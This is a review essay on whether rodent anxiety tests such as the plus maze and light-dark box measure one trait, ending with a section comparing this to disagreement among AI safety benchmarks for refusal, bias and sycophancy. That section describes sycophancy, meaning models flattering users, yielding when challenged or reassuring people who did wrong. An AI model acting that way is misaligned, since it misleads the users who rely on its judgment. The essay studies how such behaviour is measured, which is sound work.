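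Much of this improvement is expected, because averaging reduces chance variation in the scores. Suppose two tests have a true correlation of 0.6, and a single session of each has a reliability of 0.4. Chance variation reduces the observed correlation to 0.24, below the 0.27 needed for significance with 54 rats. Averaging three sessions of each test raises the reliability to 0.67 and the observed correlation to 0.40, which is clearly significant, although the true correlation is still 0.6.

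This is good evidence that earlier studies underestimated how much the tests have in common. It doesn't show what they have in common, because averaging strengthens correlations due to any lasting trait, including general activity.

The mouse results are especially open to this objection. In rats, time scores varied together across the three tests about as well as entry scores did, but in mice only entry scores did so consistently. So the agreement between the tests in Varga's mice rests on entries, the kind of score that depends most on movement. Measuring how much the same mice walked in a familiar cage would help to separate the two explanations.

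The rat scores include time, which makes them less dependent on activity. However, the single score used only time, while the summary score used time and entries, so an improvement from one to the other could come from the extra sessions, the extra measure, or both. The mouse comparison avoids this problem because both scores used entries.

Varga and colleagues also chose their measures partly because they produced the strongest correlations between tests. They left out latency, the delay before an animal first enters the exposed area, because summary scores that included it agreed less well. Selecting measures this way tends to exaggerate the agreement between tests in the animals used for the selection. This is much less of a problem for the experiments on isolation and fear conditioning, which used other animals.

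### Predicting behaviour under harsher light

If averaged scores reflect a lasting trait, they should predict an animal's later behavior. Varga and colleagues correlated scores from the first three weeks with later scores calculated from the same measures under harsher light. Summary scores predicted the later scores better than single scores did, and composites of all three tests predicted them best, with a correlation of up to 0.78 (about 61% shared variance).

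Closeness in time does not explain all of the improvement in prediction from using summary scores. An animal's third visit may resemble its fourth simply because both come late in the series, which would help a summary score that includes the third. But the summary scores that best predicted later behaviour did better than most single scores from the first, second or third session.

But the fourth week was a less demanding test than it seems. Brighter light did not reduce the time male rats spent in the lit side of the box. Mice spent less time on the open arms under harsher light than on their first visit, but no less than on their third, so the fall may have come from repetition rather than light. For these scores, predicting behaviour "under aversive conditions" is close to predicting behaviour on a fourth visit to the same apparatus. A correlation of 0.78 shows that the animals differed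 in a lasting way, but the lasting difference could be in anxiety or in how much they moved.

### Fear, startle and stress hormones

Outcomes from other tests are more informative. After the three weeks of tests, the 28 Long-Evans rats received shocks in one box. The researchers later measured how much the rats froze in that box and in another, safe one. Freezing in the safe box was meant to show generalised fear, the spread of fear from a dangerous place to harmless ones, which is typical of post-traumatic stress disorder. Single scores predicted this freezing poorly, while more complex scores did notably better, especially composites of all three tests. However, accuracy was weak when the researchers used the scores to sort the rats into low and high freezers.

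Varga and colleagues point out that people with high trait anxiety also generalise fear more, which supports their interpretation. However, there is some doubt about what the freezing measured, because the rats did not freeze significantly more in the shock box than on their first visit to the safe one. Some rats may simply have frozen more than others wherever they were, which would also have reduced their entries into exposed areas.

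Startle is a useful check because it doesn't require walking. No score, single or averaged, predicted how strongly the rats startled at a loud noise. Varga and colleagues take this as a sign that their scores are specific, but their argument assumes that startle is unrelated to anxiety, and Trullas and Skolnick's comparison of seven mouse strains suggests that the two are related. With 28 rats, a correlation has to reach about 0.37 to be significant, so the experiment could have missed a weak relationship. It still doesn't support the idea that the averages measure a general tendency to be anxious.

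Corticosterone, a stress hormone, doesn't depend on walking either. It rose sharply after a test, but neither the resting level nor the level after the test correlated with the behavioural scores. This is weaker evidence against interpreting the scores as anxiety, because hormone levels and avoidance often don't match in individual animals. For example, Bicakci and colleagues gave mice electric shocks, grouped the mice by how much their avoidance of light increased afterwards, and found no difference in corticosterone between the groups.

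The averages predicted behaviour that involves moving about or standing still, but not startle or corticosterone responses, which involve neither. Activity would explain this pattern, but so might differences in how well startle and corticosterone reflect lasting anxiety.

### Rats reared alone

Another cohort tested whether averaging makes it easier to detect the effects of a known cause of anxiety. Researchers reared rats either in groups of four or alone from weaning, at 21 days old, until adulthood. Isolation at this age is a common animal model of childhood neglect. The rats then took only the plus maze and the light-dark box, three times under ordinary conditions and once under harsher light. These are the effect sizes for the difference between the two groups:

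| Test | Single sessions | Average of first two | Average of first three | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus maze | 0.05 to 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Light-dark box | 0.81 to 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| Both combined | 0.65 to 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

In the plus maze, no single session showed a significant effect of isolation after correction for multiple comparisons, but the scores averaged across sessions did. A laboratory that had run the test only once would have reported that isolation made no difference. This is probably the best practical argument for repeating the test.

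Averaging helped much less in the light-dark box, where the first session alone gave an effect size of 0.99. That is larger than the effect size for any plus-maze average, so the choice of test mattered more than the number of repeats. Adding the third session to the plus-maze average reduced the effect size because the groups barely differed in that session.

The size of the gain also roughly indicates how reliable each test was in these rats. Averaging three sessions reduces the chance variation within each group, so it should multiply the typical single-session effect size by √(3 / (1 + 2*r*)), where *r* is the correlation between sessions. The actual gains imply an *r* of about 0.14 for the plus maze and 0.78 for the light-dark box. These estimates are crude because there were only 30 rats, but they fit the other evidence that the box is more reliable.

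### Genes that go with the scores

Varga and colleagues also tested which genes became more or less active as each score rose. They measured the activity of all the genes in tissue from the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps regulate anxiety. The tissue came from 27 male rats that covered the whole range of composite scores.

For the plus maze, summary scores were associated with about eight times as many genes as single scores were, and for the light-dark box, three times as many. Neither kind of score from the open field was associated with any genes. Genes associated with single scores were mostly involved in metabolism and stress, while many of those associated with summary scores were involved in plasticity, the brain's ability to change its connections. The researchers suggest that these genes could lead to treatments for trait anxiety.

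One would expect a more reliable score to match more genes. But the composite of all three tests, averaged over all three repeats, matched only two, both of which the light-dark summary score had also matched. If the three tests measure one underlying trait, the composite should be its best measure and should match more genes than any single test, or at least a similar number. Varga and colleagues call the result "somewhat disappointing" but not unexpected, arguing that the tests had largely different gene correlates and may therefore represent distinct manifestations of anxiety.

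That reply is reasonable, but it weakens their main argument. If the plus maze and the light-dark box involve mostly different genes, much of what is stable in each score is probably specific to that test. Averaging repeats of one test would preserve this part, but averaging across tests would dilute it. That dilution would explain why the composite did so badly.

The gene lists also need replication. When the researchers measured 45 of the genes with a second method, only 8 gave significantly matching results. They explain that most of the others differed too little between rats for the second method to detect. In the amygdala, another region involved in anxiety, 7 of the 45 were related to an anxiety score. The tissue came from rats that had already completed all the tests, so some differences in gene activity could be effects of the testing rather than causes of the rats' behaviour.

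### The reply on one-trial tolerance

One-trial tolerance is a problem for repeated testing in the plus maze. Varga and colleagues separate the fall in exploration from the loss of response to benzodiazepines. They argue that the drug response has had too much influence, because researchers developed the maze to detect benzodiazepines and then treated anything that reduced their effect as a threat to the maze's validity. Many other drugs and conditions have no effect in the standard maze but affect behaviour when the surroundings are more unpleasant or the animal has been under stress. Varga and colleagues accept that exploration falls with repetition, but argue that repeated visits still add useful information and that the light-dark box avoids most of the problem.

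Varga and colleagues are right that a test can measure trait anxiety without responding to diazepam every time. Their isolation experiment shows that repeated plus-maze scores can detect something that one score misses. But this doesn't address the evidence, described by Armario and Nadal, that different factors influence the first and second visits. An average over visits may mix several tendencies, though it could still predict later behaviour fairly well. Varga and colleagues gave no anxiolytic drug, so their experiments cannot show whether the averaged scores respond to one.

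### Three light-dark tests

For researchers who can't run nine tests on every animal, Varga and colleagues recommend three light-dark tests a day apart, scored by both time and entries. The light-dark box outperformed the plus maze in all their comparisons. Two sessions in the box gave 96% of the maximum predictive power, and the third mainly helped to find genes. They add that combining the box with the plus maze can give a more complete assessment.

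This is sensible advice for getting a reliable score, but repeating one test cannot remove what is peculiar to that test. A mouse with poor eyesight will seem bold in the light-dark box every time. Suppose 20% of the variance in a single score comes from general trait anxiety, 20% from lasting differences that affect only that test, and 60% from chance. The reliability is then 0.4, and the share due to general trait anxiety changes with the plan:

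| Plan | Sessions | Share due to general trait anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| One test, once | 1 | 20% |
| One test, three times | 3 | 33% |
| Three tests, once each | 3 | 43% |
| Three tests, three times each | 9 | 60% |

Three sessions measure the general trait better if each uses a different test than if all three use the same one. Even unlimited repeats of one test could not raise the trait's share above 50%. This comparison assumes that the three tests are equally good, and they evidently aren't. If the plus maze is as unreliable as the isolation experiment suggests, replacing a light-dark session with a plus-maze session might make the average a worse measure of the trait.

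The recommended schedule is also tighter than the one in the experiments, which repeated each test about once a week with other tests in between. Van der Staay and colleagues found that rats' light-dark scores were steady over three consecutive days, which is encouraging, but they did not use those scores to predict anything else.

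## Competing explanations of the low agreement

Results from the three tests agree weakly for individual animals, rather better for the average effects of treatments, and inconsistently for strains. At least five explanations fit this pattern. They differ on whether rodents have one kind of anxiety, several kinds, or none that these tests can measure, and therefore on what a researcher should conclude when the plus maze and the light-dark box give different results.

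### One anxiety and a lot of noise

The simplest explanation is that each animal has a single lasting level of anxiety and all three tests measure it, but a five-minute score mostly reflects chance or a passing state. Varga and colleagues lean toward this explanation when they interpret what their averaged scores have in common as trait anxiety. Ramos (2008), in *Animal models of anxiety: do I need multiple tests?*, adds that an animal's emotional state changes over short periods, so researchers can misjudge how similar two tests are. Ramos proposes combining the current tests in one apparatus and testing each animal in a single session.

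A joined apparatus would remove one cause of disagreement, but it could also make scores agree for a temporary reason. A rat still upset by rough handling would avoid every exposed part of the apparatus that day, so its scores would match even if its lasting tendencies differed between the parts. Researchers would need to retest the same rats on another day to distinguish a temporary upset from a lasting tendency.

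Noise explains some of the disagreement. Ramos and Mormède cite evidence that correlations between measures of emotionality can be higher when researchers add up scores from several days. But if noise explained all the disagreement, the correlation between tests should be close to 1 after correction for unreliability. In the cross of Roman rats, the correlation between open-arm time and distance in the centre of the open field was 0.16. Correction would raise this to 1 only if both scores had a reliability of about 0.16, which is roughly half of one laboratory's figure for open-arm time in rats.

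If two tests measure the same anxiety and disagree only because of noise, a score from a much more reliable test should predict a score from the less reliable one better than an earlier score from the less reliable test does. The isolation experiment by Varga and colleagues implied correlations between sessions of about 0.14 for the plus maze and 0.78 for the light-dark box. A single score from the box should therefore correlate at √(0.14 × 0.78), or 0.33, with a single score from the maze. Single scores in their experiments did not correlate consistently. This counts somewhat against noise as the only cause, although the two reliabilities are rough and a correlation of 0.33 would go undetected in a group of 54 rats about a third of the time.

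### Several kinds of anxiety

File concluded from factor analysis that three tests each measured a different type of anxiety, and Ramos and Mormède developed the idea into a general account. On this view, a rat that is anxious on an open arm may not be anxious when it meets an unfamiliar rat.

Ramos and Mormède think animals could differ in what alarms them, in the emotional state that follows, or in how they express it. File's results suggest differences in what alarms them, because the tests used threats as different as electric shock, elevated open spaces and an unfamiliar rat. Other results suggest differences in how animals express emotion. Brown Norway rats defecate a lot in a new place but move about freely, while Lewis rats avoid the centre of an open field without defecating much or moving less. If Ramos and Mormède are right, a gene that acts on the central emotional state should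 affect many tests, while one that acts on perception or on the gut should affect only a few.

The Maudsley rats illustrate why the idea of a single "emotionality" lost support. Broadhurst bred one line to defecate frequently in the open field and another to defecate infrequently, and later reviewed more than 100 studies of them. Ramos and Mormède report that of the 280 differences in that review, 132 had no clear bearing on emotionality and 42 contradicted the prediction. That leaves 106 in the expected direction, or 72% of those that could be interpreted. However, the supposedly more emotional line had a lower heart rate in stressful situations. The lines evidently differed in more than defecation, but a single general trait would explain the results only moderately well.

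It is too easy to propose another kind of anxiety whenever two tests disagree. Separate factors are weak evidence for separate anxieties, because the usual rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated. In one analysis that Ramos and Mormède cite, 32 measures of supposed emotionality produced 12 factors, but few people would conclude that rats have 12 emotions. To be testable, the theory of several anxieties has to specify in advance which tests involve the same one. If fear of open spaces is one kind, results from the plus maze and the open field should agree fairly well with each other and less well with results from social tests. The correlation of 0.16 counts against that version of the theory, though noise could account for part of the shortfall.

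Different kinds of anxiety could also share a common component. Ramos and Mormède describe a review that found three recurring factors in open-field studies and, above them, a broader factor of emotional stability. If approach-avoidance tests have a similar structure, their results should correlate weakly but positively.

### One anxiety hidden by other traits

Armario and Nadal think tests rank strains differently because of traits unrelated to anxiety. Differences in eyesight, hearing and activity could likewise hide a single underlying anxiety trait when individual animals are compared, and repeating a test doesn't remove their influence.

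This explanation implies that the tests should agree better once researchers measure the interfering traits and adjust for them. Activity is the obvious candidate, but in the Roman cross it can't be hiding much. Open-arm time had a correlation of 0.00 with movement in a plain cage. Suppose distance in the centre had a correlation of 0.5 with that movement. Adjusting for it would then raise the correlation between the two anxiety scores only from 0.16 to

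0.16 / √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.18.

Eyesight, hearing or activity in the maze itself might matter more. If the correlations stayed as low after careful adjustment for all the plausible traits, this explanation would be doubtful.

The theory that the tests measure a single anxiety plus some interference can be hard to distinguish from the theory of several anxieties. Ramos and Mormède describe an analysis of the plus maze that found one factor apparently related to the openness of the arms and another related to their height. Someone who believes in a single anxiety would treat fear of heights as interference, while someone who believes in several would count it as one of them, and psychiatrists classify phobias as anxiety disorders. Both theories allow for a lasting influence that is specific to one test, and they differ only on whether that influence is itself a form of anxiety. Correlations between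 scores can't settle this. It might help to find that hormone levels or heart rate rose in the animals that avoid the open arms but not the light.

### A preference for shelter

A more radical explanation is that the tests do not measure anxiety at all. Ennaceur (2014) argued in *Tests of unconditioned anxiety* that researchers had not shown that the plus maze, the light-dark box and the open field separate anxiety from simple avoidance or a natural preference. Ennaceur and Chazot (2016) give the argument in more detail in *Preclinical animal anxiety research*.

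One explanation starts from the usual distinction between fear and anxiety but emphasizes escape. A frightened animal can reduce its fear by getting away, whereas an anxious one can't tell whether approaching or retreating will make it safer. The plus maze offers an obvious retreat. A rat that runs into a closed arm has escaped the exposed area, and if it stays there, it may simply feel safe.

Researchers usually explain these tests as a conflict between the rat's wish to explore and its avoidance of open spaces. *To Approach or Avoid* (La-Vu, Tobias and colleagues, 2020), an introduction for students, presents this conflict as the basis of the tests. Ennaceur and Chazot object that researchers observe only the avoidance and assume the wish to explore. A few early visits to the open arms could come from impulsiveness, curiosity or a search for an exit, and the visits become rarer as the session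 goes on. Rodents are also probably more anxious in the open than in a burrow, yet these tests count animals that stay hidden as more anxious.

Their most direct evidence comes from adding a refuge to an apparatus that had none. Some strains ventured much further than others without the refuge, but once it was added, mice of an anxious strain (BALB/c) and two calmer ones (C57BL/6J and CD-1) all spent most of their time inside it and did not enter the arms. If shelter can hide the difference between calm and anxious strains, a test with built-in shelter may not measure it.

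This explanation can also account for disagreement between the tests, because a mouse could like walls without liking darkness, or the reverse.

Ennaceur and Chazot also compiled plus-maze results for many strains, mostly estimating the figures from published tables and graphs. They found that the standard scores often conflict, so a strain can look bold by one score and timid by another. In one study, A/J mice made 27% of their arm entries into the open arms but spent 65% of their time there. In another, C57BL/6J mice made 39% of their entries into the open arms but spent only 1% of their time there.

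They also reject validating tests by their response to drugs. A memory test has to measure memory, whether the animal has had a stroke or is a model of Alzheimer's disease, and nobody would define the test by the drug that improves the score. They think an anxiety test should likewise have a sound rationale before anyone uses it to judge drugs. They complain, too, that a new test is hard to publish unless it responds to benzodiazepines and has been compared with the plus maze.

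### A maze with nowhere to hide

Ennaceur and Chazot's alternative is a raised maze without walls. Eight or nine arms surround a central platform, each connected to it by a bridge that slopes upwards at about 40 degrees. The experimenter tips the mouse gently out of a beaker onto the platform and leaves it to explore for 10 to 12 minutes. The mouse can't see from the platform what lies at the far end, and no part of the maze is obviously safe.

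Crossings onto the bridges indicate activity, and crossings from the bridges into the arms indicate low anxiety. Ennaceur and Chazot consider a mouse to have stopped avoiding the arms once it visits them at least eight times in a session and enters an arm nearly every time it goes onto a bridge.

In a single session, C57BL/6J mice averaged 12 arm visits and CD-1 mice averaged 5. In the other four strains, 80% of the mice made none. Blindness doesn't easily explain the pattern, because C3H mice made about 8 bridge crossings and CBA mice about 22, though both strains have degenerating retinas. When the researchers restricted the animals' food and repeated the test, BALB/c mice needed about five sessions to reach eight visits, while the two calmer strains needed one or two. Avoidance therefore fell with experience, whereas in the plus maze it usually grows.

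The maze also seems to separate boldness from activity better than the older tests. Dizocilpine, a drug that makes mice hyperactive, increased bridge crossings in C57BL/6J mice but reduced arm visits when given from the first session. In a plus maze, the extra movement might have looked like reduced anxiety.

The results with anxiolytics are less impressive. Diazepam did not increase arm visits in BALB/c mice, and it reduced them in the other two strains. On another of the laboratory's open tests, a raised platform with steep slopes, diazepam brought every BALB/c mouse onto the slopes in the first session. Ennaceur and Chazot suggest that diazepam impairs the spatial memory a mouse needs to deal with eight or nine arms. This may be true, but two of their open tests gave conflicting results with diazepam and they offered the explanation after seeing the result, which is what they criticise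 in research on the older tests.

The SSRI fluoxetine did better at first. After two weeks of daily injections, treated BALB/c mice entered the arms in their first session, while mice injected with salt water did not. By the third session, the salt-water group also entered the arms freely. A third group, injected only on test days, never entered them freely. Two weeks of handling thus had a large effect even without the drug. Each group contained only eight mice.

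Arm visits may also be an ambiguous measure of anxiety. Ennaceur and Chazot say that mice in the open try to escape or find a refuge, and that the maze uses this motive. A mouse desperate to escape might then visit more arms than a calm one, so the score would depend on two opposed tendencies, as open-arm time does. Ennaceur and Chazot acknowledge that their results come from a few animals in one laboratory and that others need to repeat them.

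### Replies to the shelter explanation

The main evidence against the shelter explanation comes from drugs and stressors. Benzodiazepines reduce avoidance of the open arms, several anxiety-provoking drugs increase it, and restraint and isolation also affect these scores. These results would be surprising if animals avoided the open arms only because they like cover. A drug could change that preference, but defenders of the shelter explanation would have to say why it so often changes in the direction expected from anxiety.

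The reply is weaker where the drug results are erratic. *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* had already found effects that varied in direction. A follow-up, *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety* (2024), notes that under comparable conditions, diazepam increased the number of squares crossed in the open field about as often as it reduced it. HARKing means forming a hypothesis after seeing the results. Reduced exploration makes this easy because a researcher can attribute it to either anxiety or sedation.

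Housing is a useful check because it involves no drug. *Conventional laboratory housing increases morbidity and mortality in research rodents* (2022) pooled experiments that compared standard cages with enriched ones. Animals from standard cages looked more anxious in all three tests, with effect sizes of 1.63 in the light-dark box, 0.97 in the plus maze and 0.75 in the open field. These effect sizes did not differ significantly. One would expect this pattern if the tests partly measured the same anxiety. But mice from enriched cages may have more practice at exploring, and the results varied a good deal between studies.

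Pellow's confinement experiment counts against part of Ennaceur and Chazot's argument. The rats' stress hormones suggest that the open arms are unpleasant, not merely less attractive, and that entering a closed arm does not end the stress. However, these rats were confined, and rats free to come and go might be calmer. Ramos and Mormède describe an experiment by Misslin and Cigrang that supports this possibility. Animals forced into a new area had raised corticosterone and defecated more, while animals that chose to enter it showed neither effect.

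Another experiment fits the shelter explanation better. According to Ramos and Mormède, Treit and colleagues exposed rats to a maze with open and closed alleys on 18 consecutive days, and the rats' avoidance of the open alleys did not decrease. Anxiety about an unfamiliar place should fade as nothing bad happens, whereas a preference for walls should persist. However, rats that had learned that the open alleys lead nowhere would also keep avoiding them.

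The refuge experiment also proves less than it first appears to. The plus maze already contains shelter, yet mice still spend a substantial part of their first session on the open arms, with large differences between strains. So shelter doesn't always suppress exploration. It may do so in Ennaceur and Chazot's maze because the alternative is a steep climb to an unseen place. Their argument establishes that a mouse sitting in a closed arm isn't necessarily anxious at that moment, but not that its choice to stay there is unrelated to how easily it becomes anxious. People with a phobia of lifts, for example, are often calm on the stairs, even though avoiding lifts is part of the phobia.

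To refute the shelter explanation, researchers would have to show that animals with a stronger preference for cover are also more anxious on measures that don't involve choosing a place. Varga and colleagues found mixed evidence of this. Their averaged scores predicted how much rats froze after shocks, but not their startle responses or corticosterone levels.

### A label for a collection of signs

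The first three explanations assume that anxiety is something inside the animal that causes its scores. Scores with a common cause should correlate, so low correlations need explaining. But some measures are useful even though their scores don't have a common cause.

Doctors and midwives give a newborn an Apgar score by rating heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour from 0 to 2 each, then adding the ratings for a total out of 10. The signs often go together, but a baby may have a good heart rate and poor muscle tone. The total still helps staff judge the baby's condition, and they can use it without assuming that a single underlying quantity causes all five signs.

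Bollen and Lennox set out the general distinction in 1991. A trait causes its effect indicators, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer, whereas causal indicators help make up the concept, as income and education help make up social status. Effect indicators of one trait should correlate with one another, but causal indicators may correlate strongly, not at all or even negatively. Dropping one of several thermometers loses some precision, while dropping education from social status changes what the term means.

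"Anxiety" in rodents might be a convenient name for a set of behaviours, such as avoiding open arms, avoiding light and keeping to walls. Neither low nor high correlations between the measures would then count against the idea, since the parts of a composite may or may not vary together. Researchers would have to judge the label by its usefulness. It would be worth keeping if a combined score predicted a drug's effect in patients, or an animal's later behaviour, better than any single measure did. It would be misleading if the measures responded to treatments in opposite directions.

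If anxiety is only the total of its parts, as this explanation holds, we have no reason to expect it to have its own brain circuit or set of genes, although each part may. Varga and colleagues were disappointed that their composite of all three tests matched only two genes, but on this view the result is unsurprising. Most researchers who use these tests want to find the biological causes of anxiety, however, so they can't adopt the composite view without giving up much of what they hoped to learn.

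### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Repeated testing | Correlations across strains | Drug effects | Value of a test battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One anxiety with noise | averaging sessions brings the correlation between tests close to 1 | high, with enough animals per strain | same direction in every test | high: each test adds information about one trait |
| Several anxieties | each test becomes more consistent, but tests stay partly separate | moderate or low, even with many strains | some drugs reliably affect one test and not another | high if scores stay separate, low if averaged |
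| One anxiety hidden by other traits | correlation rises, then levels off below 1 | erratic between two strains, clear across many | same direction after allowing for sedation and other side effects | high if the tests have different weaknesses |
| Preference for shelter | preference persists or grows | depend on liking for walls and for darkness | a change only if the drug alters preference, perception, risk-taking or movement | a better measure of preference, not of anxiety |
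| Collection of signs | no fixed prediction | no fixed prediction | may differ for each sign | depends on which signs belong in the definition |

Researchers have partly checked the predictions about repeated testing. Varga and colleagues found that correlations between the tests grew as they averaged more sessions, so the tests have something lasting in common. Three sessions are too few to show whether the correlation would approach 1 or level off below it. The plus maze is poorly suited to answering this, because its scores may reflect different motives after the first visit.

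The evidence on strains is mixed. The tests agreed well across six strains of rats, but the light-dark box and the plus maze did not agree across nine strains of mice. Ennaceur and Chazot cite contradictory results from many comparisons between pairs of strains as evidence against the tests. But Armario and Nadal would also expect such contradictions if other traits obscured a single underlying anxiety. If comparing two strains is not enough to validate a test, it is not enough to refute one either. A study of 15 or more strains that also measured eyesight, hearing and activity would be much more informative.

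Most of the drug evidence concerns diazepam, and much of it comes from experiments that used one test at a time. Average effects in the same direction across tests suggest that the tests share some influence. Evidence for the theory of several anxieties would have to be more specific, such as one drug that reliably affects the plus maze but not the light-dark box and another that does the reverse, both at doses that don't sedate. Ramos and Mormède report that Handley and McBlane saw the variable effects of serotonin drugs in the plus maze as a sign that the test involves several mechanisms of anxiety. That is possible, but small groups and different procedures would also produce variable results.

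*50 years of hurdles and hope in anxiolytic drug discovery* (Griebel and Holmes, 2013) describes the poor record of drug discovery. That record could fit all five explanations, so it doesn't help to choose between them.

On the present evidence, noise explains some of the low agreement but not all of it. The shelter explanation points to a real gap in the argument for the tests, but it does not easily account for the effects of stressors and drugs. It is still unclear whether there are several kinds of anxiety or one kind hidden by other traits, and both views could be partly right.

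### When averaging the tests helps

If the plus maze and the light-dark box measure the same anxiety, averaging their scores works well because independent noise partly cancels out. Lasting interference also partly cancels out if the tests have different weaknesses.

If the tests measure different anxieties, averaging their scores can hide a real effect. Suppose two tests measure unrelated anxieties, and a drug reduces only the one measured by the plus maze, with an effect size of 0.8. If the scores are standardized, the drug changes their average by half as much, 0.4. The standard deviation of the average of two unrelated scores is 1 / √2, or about 0.71, so the effect size falls to 0.4 / 0.71, or about 0.57. The researcher would need twice as many animals to detect it. If the drug reduced one anxiety and increased the other equally, the average would not change. Averaging could also hide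 the effect of an earlier visit to the plus maze on Rodgers and Shepherd's mice, which afterward looked more anxious in the plus maze but less anxious in the light-dark box.

If anxiety is a collection of signs, an average of those signs can't be right or wrong until someone decides which ones to include. In a study by Börchers and colleagues, female rats looked less anxious than males when judged by exploration but more anxious when judged by startle. From the same data, a laboratory that averaged the plus maze with the open field would conclude that the females were less anxious, while one that gave enough weight to startle would conclude that they were more anxious.

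## When behavioural tests of one AI disposition disagree

Researchers who test AI models for bias or dishonesty make much the same inference as researchers who put mice in a plus maze. Both infer a disposition, a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, from behaviour in a test. Most of the AI models tested are large language models, programs that learn to produce text from an enormous body of writing and are then trained further to shape how they respond to users.

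The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. One benchmark might consist of several hundred requests for help with crimes, scored by how many the model refuses. The models that refuse most on one such benchmark are often not the ones that refuse most on another, although they should be if refusing these requests is a disposition.

### Fifty-six benchmarks and fifty-three models

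In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Seventeen test capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 test safety concepts such as refusal, bias and privacy. Benchmark designers describe their aims inconsistently, so the researchers had to judge which benchmarks shared a concept.

They dropped eight benchmarks whose rankings they did not trust. On four, the best models barely beat the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended too much on whether a model used the expected answer format. One of these required one-word answers throughout, although 52 of its 1,000 questions had two-word answers. A model that followed the instruction got those questions wrong, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

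Desai and colleagues then ranked the models on each remaining benchmark and correlated the rankings, adapting Campbell and Fiske's method. Benchmarks of the same capability concept generally agreed. For refusal, bias and safety detection (recognising unsafe text), correlations between two benchmarks of the same concept varied widely and were often close to zero or negative.

Some safety benchmarks agreed better with capability tests than with each other. BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, is the clearest case. A typical question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may pick John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, by an average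 of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Desai and colleagues add that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

A benchmark's format, meaning how it collects and scores answers, also mattered. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice, some compare a free answer with a reference text, and some use an LLM judge, a second language model that grades the answers. Desai and colleagues estimated how much the correlation between two benchmarks depended on sharing a concept and how much on sharing a format. The coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between LLM judges and all other formats, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to about zero.

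This comparison covered only benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, so it does not show that format matters more than concept for tests of bias or privacy. Format and concept also overlap, because free-answer refusal tests typically use an LLM judge. But one multiple-choice refusal test resembled other multiple-choice tests more than the free-answer refusal tests, which is hard to explain if the refusal tests all mainly measure refusal.

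In all 56 benchmarks, the model gets one prompt and gives one answer. Agreement might be better or worse in long conversations, or when a model carries out tasks with software tools. Desai and colleagues also warn against treating weak correlations as proof that the tests are badly made. A safety concept may have several dimensions, or depend on the user and the task, and two good tests of different dimensions need not agree.

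### One set of answers, five scores

A benchmark combines prompts with a scoring method, and researchers can separate the two by swapping them between benchmarks. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) did this with five benchmarks of harmful answers and 13 fairly small open models. They collected each model's answer to every prompt once, then scored those answers with all five methods.

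The scorer from a benchmark called ForbiddenQuestions classed 97% of answers to that benchmark's prompts as unsafe. The scorer from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, classed about 12% of the same answers as unsafe. The first counts almost any answer as unsafe, while the second requires specific harmful detail. The difference comes from the scoring alone, as it does when researchers use different formulas to calculate open-arm time for the same animals.

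On average, changing the scorer shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, though this held for only 8 of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the kind of harm. For fraud, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.84, slightly above the 0.81 between fraud and other harms within one benchmark. For privacy, the corresponding correlations were 0.29 and 0.69, so a model's ranking on privacy depended more on the benchmark than on the harm.

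The high correlation for fraud seems to conflict with the weak agreement that Desai and colleagues found for refusal. The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Khan and Hadfield-Menell included three models altered to stop them refusing. Such extreme cases raise correlations, as pooling two very different strains of mice does, and can hide disagreement about ordinary models. The models in the middle of the ranking did move around a good deal. One model adapted for finance moved across nine of the 13 places, depending on the combination of prompts and scorer.

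The form of the question also affects the results. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave models the same items with and without answer options. Without the options, the share of answers that did not unduly agree with the user was 19.6 percentage points higher. Scoring may explain part of this gap, since an LLM judge graded the open-ended answers and a program scored the multiple-choice ones.

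Gringras also tested six models inside software that splits a task among several calls to the model, as many products do. In one such setup, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse on the sycophancy items, while Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Using the same correction for every model to account for testing conditions would therefore not work.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy in a language model means flattery or undue agreement with the user. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini models ranked as the most sycophantic on one benchmark and the least sycophantic on another.

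The benchmarks test very different things. *SycEval* asked three models questions about mathematics and medicine and measured how often they changed their answers when the user disputed them. *ELEPHANT* measured how much 11 models protected the user's self-image, such as by reassuring people who described doing something clearly wrong. A model could easily keep its answer to a mathematics question when challenged and still reassure users who had behaved badly.

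The contrast is smaller than it sounds. SycEval found similar rates of sycophancy in all three models, from 56.7% for ChatGPT to 62.5% for Gemini, the "most sycophantic". In about three quarters of the cases that SycEval counted as sycophantic, the model started with a wrong answer and switched to a correct one after the user objected. A model that makes more mistakes at the start has more opportunities to do this, so the score probably depends partly on knowledge.

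Syco-bench runs four tests of sycophancy on the same models. They measure whether a model sides with the user against a friend, shifts its position towards the user's, rates an idea more highly when the user claims it as their own, and plays along with delusional statements. Models differed substantially on each test, but the correlations between tests were generally weak. According to the benchmark's site, the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or some may measure it poorly.

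Better data alone will not settle which test is right, because researchers disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, 94% of whom agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. Most counted deference to a user's claims and open flattery as sycophantic, but they were divided over subtler behaviour such as softening criticism to spare someone's feelings. Of the 70 papers Ye and colleagues reviewed, 44 dealt with openly agreeing with factual errors and only one with quietly lowering standards for a user.

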